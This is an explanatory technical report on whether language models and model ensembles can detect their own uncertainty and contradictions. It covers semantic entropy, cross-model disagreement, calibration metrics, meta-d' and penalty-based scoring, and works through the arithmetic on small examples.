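# Testing whether groups of language models detect their own uncertainty and contradictions

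## What a self-monitoring system claims to do

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Its wrong answers usually read no differently from its right ones. One proposed remedy is a self-monitoring system, which assesses, without an answer key, whether its own answers are correct and compatible with each other. The system may be a single model or an ensemble, which is a set of different models, or copies of one model, whose answers the system compares or combines.

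Researchers often discuss self-monitoring as metacognition, the psychologists' word for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, surveyed the field and found no agreed definition for language models. Some studies they reviewed report behaviour that resembles reflection, while others conclude that models are still far from giving useful confidence judgments. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that the metacognition of people and models sometimes looks alike but that many differences remain. Some of the disagreement probably comes from treating several separate claims as one.

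### One question through an ensemble

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the target of the drug sotorasib?" as an example. The right answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant protein. Given identical instructions, a model may answer G12C on one attempt and G12D, a different mutation, on the next.

Suppose three models get the question, and two answer G12C and one answers G12D. The system compares the answers by meaning, since "KRAS G12C" and "it binds the G12C mutant of KRAS" should count as the same answer. It turns the comparison into an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. (Confidence is the same information with the sign reversed.) If the score is below a threshold, the system gives the majority answer. If the score is above it, the system abstains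 (declines to answer or withdraws its answer), reports that its members conflict, or uses more computation to try again.

Real systems do not always follow that order. Courchaine, Sethi and Qiu (2026), in *Implementation of a Metacognition Framework for Self-Awareness and Self-Regulation*, built an ensemble in which each node reads the question and, before answering it, reports five numbers between 0 and 100: emotional response, correctness, familiarity of the problem, conflicting information and importance of the problem. The system pools the numbers and compares them with thresholds to decide whether to answer quickly or run the nodes one after another in roles such as domain expert, critic, evaluator and synthesizer. In the demonstration, a question about the capital of California took the quick route. Questions about how the fast Fourier transform works and whether people use 10% of their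 brains took the slow one. The project's page, *METIS*, presents the framework as a response to language models' difficulty in assessing their uncertainty and detecting conflicts of knowledge.

The demonstration supports less than that. All the scores are self-reported, so a "correctness" of 80 is the model's own rating. Every node runs Meta's Llama 3.2, so the ensemble consists of copies of one model. Courchaine and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and leave validation of the five dimensions for later. Three queries are also too few to show whether the slow route catches more errors.

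Pooling the nodes' scores can also remove a warning before the system decides. On the slow route, the design weights each node's numbers by that node's own correctness score, so the most doubtful node counts least. With three nodes at 90, 80 and 30, the plain average is about 67 and the weighted one is 77. For conflict, one suggested rule takes the 75th percentile of the nodes' conflict scores. With five nodes, that is the second-highest value on the usual definition, so a conflict that only one node reports is lost. There are decent reasons for both choices, since one noisy node should not halt everything.

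### Where the score comes from

The uncertainty signal that needs the least extra computation, almost none, is stated confidence, which is the percentage a model writes when asked how sure it is. It works with any model. The percentages are often poorly calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 90% are not right 90% of the time. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) also points to evidence that stated confidence is less informative than implicit signals researchers can examine in the same models. A model can therefore contain usable information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't convey to the reader.

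Token probabilities are one such implicit signal. The log-probability of an answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_i \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Length distorts this number. If every token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer has probability 0.73 and a twenty-token answer about 0.12, even though the longer answer may only restate the shorter one as a full sentence. Dividing the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens reduces this effect. Farquhar and colleagues do this, though they concede that it has little theoretical justification. Wording also distorts the number, because a model may put nearly all its probability on one meaning but split it among a dozen phrasings.

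*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Anthropic researchers, introduced P(True), which avoids the phrasing problem by asking a true-or-false question. The model proposes an answer and is then asked whether it is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True", rather than a percentage it writes out, as in stated confidence. The judgments improved when the model first saw several of its own alternative answers. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. This ability transferred only partly to new tasks, where the predictions were less well calibrated.

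Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities at all. The experimenter asks the same question several times, with the randomness of generation switched on, and looks at output consistency: how often the model gives the same answer, in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers into the same cluster when each entails the other in the context of the question, a judgment they leave to another language model. Semantic entropy is then the entropy of the clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$:

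$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(C_k \mid x)\,\ln p(C_k \mid x)$$

Here $p(C_k \mid x)$ is the estimated probability that an answer falls into cluster $C_k$. When token probabilities are unavailable, the estimate is the share of samples in that cluster.

Suppose that five attempts at the sotorasib question give "KRAS G12C", "It targets KRAS G12C", "The G12C mutant of KRAS", "KRAS G12D" and "Sotorasib inhibits KRAS G12D". There are five wordings but two meanings, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4:

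$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

If each wording had counted as a separate answer, the entropy would have been $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, the maximum for five samples and the value for five unrelated guesses. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false output, divides the entropy by that maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.42 here. With five samples the score is coarse, taking only seven possible values, because five answers can form only seven combinations of cluster sizes. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples in their main experiments.

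The entropy would be zero whether all five answers had been G12C or all five had been G12D. Agreement among a model's own samples therefore cannot expose a confident error, which is a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high confidence. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film, where the answer key has *The Kentuckian*. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim their method at what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them.

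Clustering can also separate answers that don't conflict. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method counted two meanings and the score rose.

Another source is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to each token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations to predict whether an answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the model's final hidden state as a baseline, and it performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. According to *ShED-HD* (2025), the probe in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead predicts from a single answer whether semantic entropy would be high, which avoids the need to sample more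 answers. This method presumably shares semantic entropy's weakness, because even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss every confident error.

Cross-model disagreement, the difference in meaning between different models' answers to the same question, targets those errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, start from a similarity measure between answers. They compute how much one model's answers differ from each other and subtract this from how much they differ from other models' answers. If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.40 to the other models' answers, the two differences are 0.05 and 0.60, and the cross-model term is 0.55. The model's answers are consistent, but the disagreement with other models casts doubt on them. The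 method depends on the other models not making the same mistake.

### Two words for uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) is inherent in the question, and no further knowledge of the kind allowed would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and learning can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but be unsure of that estimate because she lacks data. A language model's uncertainty would be aleatoric about the next toss of a fair coin and epistemic about the target of the drug sotorasib.

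The phrase "of the permitted sort" is difficult because whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what the analyst treats as knowable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a coin toss stops being purely aleatoric once someone knows the coin's full physical state.

Researchers also use the same term for different quantities. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has ruled out every hypothesis except two, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to happen. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined by how far the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to its minimum if defined by how many remain. Both definitions have serious defenders. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds similar confusion in commonly used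 formulas and concludes that two terms are too few for so many quantities. The estimates are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments across a wide range of methods in which supposedly aleatoric and supposedly epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

Papers on language models are inconsistent in how they explain the variation among one model's repeated answers. Hamidieh and colleagues call it aleatoric. Farquhar and colleagues say they do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, yet they attribute the errors this variation exposes to a lack of knowledge. Taparia and colleagues call it decoding randomness and reserve "knowledge gaps" for disagreement among separately adapted copies of a model. These are three explanations of essentially the same measurement. The aleatoric explanation, that the variation is inherent in the question,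 is the hardest to defend when the question has a single settled answer, like the one about sotorasib. It is safer to name the measurement, either output consistency for one model or cross-model disagreement for several, and to leave its cause open until an experiment has separated the possible causes.

### Monitoring and control

A score has no effect unless something acts on it. Nelson and Narens (1990), psychologists of memory, divided cognition into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which oversees it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes these flows as feedback from current activity and new commands. A student who notices that half of a vocabulary list has not stuck is monitoring, and one who then goes back over that half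 is exercising control, but many students do one without the other.

Software can also detect uncertainty and fail to act on it. If the sotorasib question gets its normalised score of 0.42 and the threshold is 0.5, the system prints an answer with no warning, even though the monitor registered a 3–2 split. The opposite failure, which may be worse, is a system that declines every medical question and so appears cautious while detecting nothing. In a middle case, a high score triggers more deliberation, as in the ensemble that Courchaine and colleagues built, but the system can still end up giving a wrong answer without reservation.

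### The five claims

In this report, a system "truly detects" its own errors and contradictions if five claims hold, each of which an experiment could refute. None of the claims is about consciousness, so passing or failing the tests below would not show whether a system feels anything. The psychology of metacognition does include feelings. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) notes that in 1979 the psychologist John Flavell distinguished feelings such as confusion from knowledge that comes to mind, and Liu and colleagues list subjective experience as a component distinct from metacognitive knowledge and regulation.

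1. The score tracks errors. This predicts that wrong answers tend to receive higher uncertainty scores than right ones, including on questions unlike those that the designers used for tuning. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with 0.5 as chance. A value that stays near 0.5 on a large and accurately marked set of questions would refute the claim for those questions.

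2. The score draws on the model's own state. This predicts that the score reflects something particular to that model, so that two models with different gaps in their knowledge get different scores on the same question. The natural rival is an outside predictor, a second model or a simple classifier that has no access to the first model's internal state. If the outside predictor forecasts the first model's errors equally well, the evidence for the claim is gone, though the claim itself might survive. A score that does not move when experimenters change what the model knows, with the text held fixed, would be a more direct refutation.

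3. The system acts on the score. This predicts that the system abstains, escalates or warns more often when the score is high, and that the answers it lets through are more accurate than they would be if it had held back the same number at random. Shuffling the scores among the questions gives a clean test. If behaviour and accuracy stay the same after the shuffle, the system was not using the score.

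4. Several models add something that one model lacks. This predicts that the ensemble's score separates right from wrong answers better than the best single-model score does at a matched budget, meaning the same number of samples or the same computation. Hamidieh and colleagues, for instance, compare two answers from each of five models with ten answers from one. If the advantage disappears once the budgets match, it came from the extra sampling and not from the variety of models.

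5. The system notices contradictions. This predicts that it flags planted contradictions, inconsistencies that the experimenter inserted at known places, more often than it flags similar passages without one. Equal rates would refute the claim. So would flags that follow any difference in wording or detail, as in the BSkyB case.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. A score may track errors without drawing on the model's state, because obscure questions are hard for almost everyone and a simple classifier can learn to recognise obscurity. A score may also reflect a real internal signal, such as the familiarity of a name, that has little to do with whether the answer is right. A system can abstain regularly without measuring uncertainty at all, by comparing a random number with a strict threshold. And if an excellent score is only displayed on a dashboard, the system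 will still give answers that the score marks as unreliable.

Results from Taparia and colleagues show that the first and fourth claims can each hold without the other. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they sampled Meta's Llama 3 8B five times per question, and the resulting semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.731. Five adapted copies of the same model, giving one answer each, scored 0.499, so the single model's score tracked errors but the ensemble added nothing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, sampling from Gemma 3 27B scored 0.383, which is worse than chance, and five adapted copies scored 0.500. There the ensemble improved on the single model, but its score was still no better than chance. The study labelled answers using a loose rule of text overlap with the reference answer, which is a poor way to mark arithmetic, so the GSM8K figures are more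 useful for showing how the two claims differ than as a finding about mathematics. Hamidieh and colleagues would also expect little from an ensemble of near-identical copies, since its members have too little room to differ.

Cross-model disagreement depends on what other models wrote, so even when it is a good signal of uncertainty, it isn't evidence that any one model has access to its own state. A good internal signal in a single model doesn't show whether a group of models would do better. A system can also have either kind of signal and not use it.

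Contradictions come closest to an exception, because if two statements exclude each other, at least one is false, so a correct flag does carry information about errors. However, the flag does not identify which statement is false, and checking for contradictions does not catch false statements that agree. A score that rates answers one at a time can rank them well and still assign low uncertainty to two incompatible statements pages apart. A system can also flag a contradiction and still print both statements. Using several models does not guarantee that they will detect a contradiction. In the design by Courchaine and colleagues, the conflict score pools each node's report of conflict, so the score will be low if every node reports none, even if their answers are incompatible.

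## How a monitor is scored

Uncertainty has no known correct values to check a monitor against. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that researchers therefore have to score a monitor against something that can be checked, usually whether the answer was correct. This requires a rule for marking answers and a measure of how well the monitor's scores match the marks. Researchers often don't state their marking rule, and the rules differ between studies whose results readers compare. Errors in the marks distort every measure below, but for now we assume the marks are right.

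Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives a confidence for each answer. Six answers are right, with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four are wrong, with confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. We compare this graded monitor with a constant monitor, which gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.6. A real test would need far more answers, but ten are enough to work through the arithmetic by hand.

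### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. If $c_i$ is the confidence of right answer $i$ and $c_j$ that of wrong answer $j$, with $n_R$ right answers and $n_W$ wrong ones, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The example has $6 \times 4 = 24$ pairs. All six right answers beat the wrong answers at 0.5 and 0.3, which gives 12 points. Against the wrong answer at 0.6, five right answers win and one ties, for 5.5 points. Against the wrong answer at 0.9, one wins and one ties, for 1.5. The total is 19, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. The constant monitor ties every pair and gets 0.5.

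AUROC can test whether the score tracks errors and whether using several models helps, provided that the scores being compared rate the same answers. It uses only the order of the confidences, so dividing all ten confidences by 10 would leave it at 0.79, even though the monitor would then give its highest-rated answer only a 9.5% chance of being right.

Mixing easy and hard questions causes a more serious problem. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A monitor that assigns 0.9 to every easy question and 0.3 to every hard one does not separate right answers from wrong ones within either set, so its AUROC within each is 0.5. On the pooled 200 questions, its AUROC is 0.81. A high AUROC on a mixed benchmark may therefore mean only that the monitor separates hard subjects from easy ones, which an outside predictor could do as well. Reporting AUROC within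 each subject or difficulty level is an easy way to check for this.

### Calibration

Expected calibration error, or ECE, asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. The experimenter sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compares each bin's share of right answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, with its average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

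The graded monitor has a mean confidence of 0.705 and an accuracy of 0.60, so it is overconfident by about ten percentage points on average. Its ECE is 0.125 with five equal-width bins (values on a boundary go into the upper bin), 0.105 with a single bin, and 0.255 with a separate bin for each distinct confidence value. Only the binning differs between these results, so an ECE is hard to interpret without its binning rule. Wide bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, while narrow bins hold so few answers that chance differences look like miscalibration.

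The constant monitor has an ECE of zero because it gives every answer a score of 0.6 and 60% of the answers are right, but it is useless for finding errors. So calibration is weak evidence that a score tracks errors. It matters more for the claim that the system acts on the score, because a rule such as "answer only above 0.75" relies on 0.75 meaning a 75% chance of being right. The system does not need calibration if its designers set the threshold from past results and new questions resemble the old ones.

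### Why honest confidence pays

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The graded monitor scores about 0.185 and the constant monitor scores 0.24. The one wrong answer that the graded monitor rated 0.9 adds 0.81 to its total of 1.85, while the other nine answers together add 1.04.

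Suppose an answer has a true probability $p$ of being right and the monitor reports $c$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

If a monitor reports confidence $c$ in an answer that has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected squared-error penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The second term does not depend on the report, so the penalty is lowest when $c = p$. With $p = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Statisticians call a rule that is optimized by reporting the true probability a proper scoring rule. The absolute distance $|c - y|$, where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is $p + c(1-2p)$, which falls as $c$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half, so the best report for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct would be 100%.

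The log score is also proper. Its penalty is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, which gives the graded monitor an average of 0.57 and the constant monitor 0.67. It penalizes extreme errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If the wrong answer at 0.9 had a confidence of 0.99 instead, the graded monitor's Brier score would rise only to 0.20, still better than the constant monitor's, but its log score would rise to 0.80, worse than the constant monitor's. At a confidence of 1 the log score would be infinite, so one rounded "100%" on a wrong answer can decide a comparison. This may be appropriate where a single confident error does great harm, but in most studies it makes the result depend too heavily on rounding.

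Both scores combine calibration with discrimination, and both depend on how often the model is right. A model with 95% accuracy that always reports 0.95 gets a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than the graded monitor's, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is fairer to compare a monitor's Brier score with the score from always reporting the same model's accuracy. For the graded monitor, that constant report would score 0.24, and the monitor scores 0.185, which is 23% lower.

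### What abstaining would gain

A risk–coverage curve shows what would happen if a system gave only its most confident answers. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. For the graded monitor:

| Lowest confidence the system accepts | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
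| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Giving only the five most confident answers cuts the error rate from 40% to 20%, but it withholds two right answers along with the three wrong ones. The error rate does not fall steadily as the system withholds more answers, because the wrong answer with 0.9 confidence is withheld only after nearly all the others.

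The area under the curve summarizes it as one number, the error rate averaged over the ten possible coverage levels, with ties split evenly. The area is 0.24 for the graded monitor, 0.40 for the constant monitor, and 0.11 for a perfect ranking of these ten answers. It gives equal weight to answering one question in ten and answering nine in ten, although few users would want a system that declines 90% of their questions. The error rate at a coverage someone would choose is usually more informative.

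A curve like this is relevant to whether the system acts on its score, but can't establish that the system does so. The experimenter draws the curve afterwards from stored answers, so it shows what abstaining would have achieved, even for a system that never abstains. The experimenter also has to choose the threshold using other questions. Anyone who chooses it from this table will pick 0.7, which has the lowest error rate of the thresholds that leave more than one answer, and that low rate is partly luck.

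### Models that differ in accuracy

All of these comparisons are most reliable when the two monitors rate the same answers. Comparisons between models can mislead, because a model's accuracy can also affect the score. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and its monitor gives every answer the same score, the area under its risk–coverage curve is 0.10. That is better than the 0.11 a perfect monitor gets on the ten answers above, only 60% of which are right. Testing an ensemble raises the same problem, because a majority vote changes some of the answers and therefore the accuracy.

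AUROC looks safer, since a constant monitor gets 0.5 at any accuracy. What a good monitor can achieve still depends on accuracy, and signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, gives a way to work out how much. Its standard case is a choice between two alternatives, such as judging statements true or false. Every statement produces some internal evidence for "true". Across true statements the evidence follows a normal distribution, and across false statements it follows another with the same spread but a lower mean. The distance between the two means, in units of that spread, is $d'$ ("d-prime"). If $H$ is the share of true statements that the model accepts and $F$ the share of false ones that it accepts, then

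$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. A model that accepts 60% of true statements and 40% of false ones has a $d'$ of 0.51. At 80% and 20% it has a $d'$ of 1.68.

An ideal monitor in this theory reads its confidence off the same evidence, and is surer the further the evidence lies from the cut-off between "true" and "false". For a model with accuracy $p$ that errs equally often in both directions, its AUROC works out as

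$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}) - p^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 0.58 at 60% accuracy, 0.76 at 80% and 0.92 at 95%. All three monitors use every bit of the evidence behind the answers. Someone who compared the raw figures would conclude that the most accurate model knows itself best, when it merely knows the subject best.

The psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction in 2012 based on a measure called meta-$d'$. This is the $d'$ that an ideal monitor would need to produce the observed confidences for right and wrong answers. Dividing it by the $d'$ measured from the answers themselves gives the ratio meta-$d'/d'$. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence used in the decision, and 0.5 means that the confidences are only as informative as those of an ideal monitor with half the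 sensitivity. The three ideal monitors above all score 1, whatever their accuracy.

This solves the comparison problem when the theory's assumptions hold, but for language models they often don't. Most question sets ask for free answers. A model might wrongly name "KRAS G12D" as the target of sotorasib, for example, but the question offers no pair of alternatives from which to compute $H$ and $F$. Experimenters can turn each answer into a true-or-false question, but that measures how well the model judges statements, which is a different task from producing them.

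The assumption of equal difficulty causes more trouble. Suppose a model knows half the facts in a true-or-false test, guesses on the rest and can tell which half is which. Its accuracy is 75%, and its confidence is 1 for known facts and 0.5 for guesses. Its AUROC is 0.83, against 0.71 for the theory's ideal monitor at that accuracy, and matching on AUROC (a shortcut for the full fit) gives a ratio of about 1.7. The monitor has no information beyond what the answers used. The ratio exceeds 1 because the theory assumes one bell curve of evidence for true statements and another for false ones, while this test mixes known facts with guesses. Factual questions probably resemble that mixture more than they resemble faint flashes on a screen.

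The ratio is also unreliable when accuracy is low, because it divides by a small $d'$. If the ten answers had been verdicts on five true and five false statements, with two mistakes in each group, $d'$ would be 0.51. An AUROC of 0.79 would correspond to a meta-$d'$ of about 1.9, and the ratio would be nearly 4. A ratio that high would result from the small divisor and having only ten data points, and wouldn't be evidence of superhuman self-knowledge.

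The confidence scale also matters, though less directly. Meta-$d'$ fits the thresholds between confidence levels from the data, so relabeling the levels makes no difference, but changing their number or where they lie can change the estimate. A coarse scale discards information. If the graded monitor could report only "at least 0.9" or "below 0.9", its AUROC would fall from 0.79 to 0.54. A full meta-$d'$ fit uses the assumed bell curves to fill in the missing detail, so it depends more on that assumption when there are few levels. Many models write 90% or 95% after almost everything, which leaves some levels nearly empty. Analysts commonly add a small constant to each level's count so that the fit will run, and with sparse data that constant can affect the result. Analysts must also choose where to divide scores that have no natural levels, such as semantic entropy.

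A ratio near 1 also does not prove that the monitor draws on the model's own state. The ratio is calculated only from confidences and correctness labels, so it can be calculated just as well for an outside predictor's guesses. For most work on language models, it seems more defensible to report AUROC alongside accuracy, with the ratio as a supplement on true two-choice tasks.

### One answer or many attempts

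When a model says it is 60% confident, the number might refer to the answer it has just written. It might instead refer to how often it would get this question right over many attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call agreement with the outcome of a single answer response calibration, and agreement with the success rate capability calibration. For a question $x$ and a model $f$, the success rate $\mu(x,f)$ is the probability that an answer sampled from the model is correct. The capability version of the Brier score replaces the outcome with this rate:

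$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{capability}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - \mu_i)^2$$

Averaged over possible answers, the ordinary Brier score equals the capability score plus the mean of $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$, which measures the randomness of the answers. This follows from the same algebra that showed honest reporting to be optimal. With only one answer per question, we therefore can't tell which of two cases produced the constant monitor's score of 0.24 in the ten-question example. The model may get each question right on 60% of attempts, in which case 0.6 is the perfect capability estimate and the capability score is 0. Or it may always get six of the questions right and always miss the other four, in which case the capability score is also 0.24.

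The success rate also differs from output consistency, because a confident error can have a consistency of 1 and a success rate of 0.

Yang and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 sampled answers per question, for three models on seven datasets. They then tested whether capability confidence or response confidence better predicts pass@k, which is whether at least one of $k$ attempts will succeed. Even an oracle for response confidence, which always labels one sampled answer correctly as right or wrong, predicts pass@k poorly. If a model succeeds on 30% of attempts and the sampled answer is wrong, the oracle predicts failure at any $k$, although 64 attempts would almost certainly include a success. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, this oracle's mean squared error for Qwen3-8B at 64 attempts was 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a capability-confidence probe trained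 to predict the success rate. Capability confidence is therefore the better guide for deciding which questions deserve more samples, while response confidence is better for deciding whether to release an answer the system already has.

The quality of stated confidence varied greatly between models in the same experiments. On MATH-500, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a capability Brier score of 0.019. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.467, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers between 0 and 1. Adjusting Qwen's confidence numbers with an order-preserving rule fitted on training questions cut its score to 0.027. This greatly improved calibration but not discrimination, because such a rule can create ties but cannot reverse the ranking of two answers.

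Random numbers are an easy baseline to beat, however. The expected score that Yang and colleagues derive for them is always at least 1/12, or 0.083, worse than that of a monitor that ignores the question and always outputs the model's mean accuracy on the test. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, random numbers score 0.211, so the constant monitor would score 0.128 or better. The trained probe scored 0.157, which is better than random numbers but worse than the constant monitor.

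### Making wrong answers cost something

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", regardless of the model's confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rule helps false answers persist. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so guessing has the higher average score however small $p$ is. A developer who chooses between models by accuracy will therefore tend to choose one that guesses when unsure over one that abstains.

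Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper reviews, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit on a scale that may still rank an admission of ignorance below a flawed answer. A later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

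The remedy is an old one from examinations. Let a wrong answer cost $L$ points and let abstaining earn zero. Answering is worthwhile when its expected score is positive:

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make a chosen threshold $t$ the break-even point, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, which is a slip; the 2026 article has 3.) In the ten-question example, a system that answers only when its confidence is above the threshold would earn these totals:

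| Penalty | Threshold | Answer everything | Constant monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −6 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −30 | 0 | 1 |

With no penalty, the three columns are identical, so the graded monitor's information does not improve the score. The bottom row also shows that the total can depend heavily on one number. If the system accepted answers at exactly 0.9, it would gain one right answer and one wrong one, and its total would drop from 1 to −7.

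Penalty scoring turns out to be a close relative of the Brier score. An equivalent scheme gives 1 for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Suppose a system with confidence $c$ answers whenever $t$ is below $c$. Averaging its score for one question over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^c y\,dt + \int_c^1 t\,dt = \frac{1 + y - (c-y)^2}{2}$$

Over many questions, the monitor's average score across all thresholds, weighted equally, is (1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2. A single penalty therefore tests the monitor at one threshold, while the Brier score tests it at all of them with equal weight. An evaluator who knows how harmful errors are in a given use should prefer the single penalty. Otherwise, the Brier score is a reasonable default.

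Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty with each question, so that the model can adjust. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at each stated threshold, it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstains otherwise. Evaluators can check this from accuracy and error rates, without asking the model for a percentage. This is one of the few measures here that observes what a system does, so it gives direct evidence about whether the system acts on its score.

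The 2026 article tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition, each model answered normally. In the other, it answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This consistency check lowered plain accuracy for all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. With a penalty of 1 for each error, however, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. Even without the check, GPT-5 changed its behaviour when the prompt stated the penalty, and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

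Stating the penalty for a wrong answer did not make the models abstain enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question. This is strong evidence of overconfidence in practice, but it does not show whether the models misjudged their chances of being right or judged them well and answered anyway. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the model picked the better of two answers and never abstained, so the gain is not evidence about monitoring.

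Penalty scores depend on how much a model knows as well as how well it recognizes what it doesn't know. At a penalty of 3, a model that answers everything and is right 95% of the time earns 0.80 points per question, while the graded monitor earns 0.10. To show that the monitor improves the score, an evaluator still has to compare it with random abstention on the same answers.

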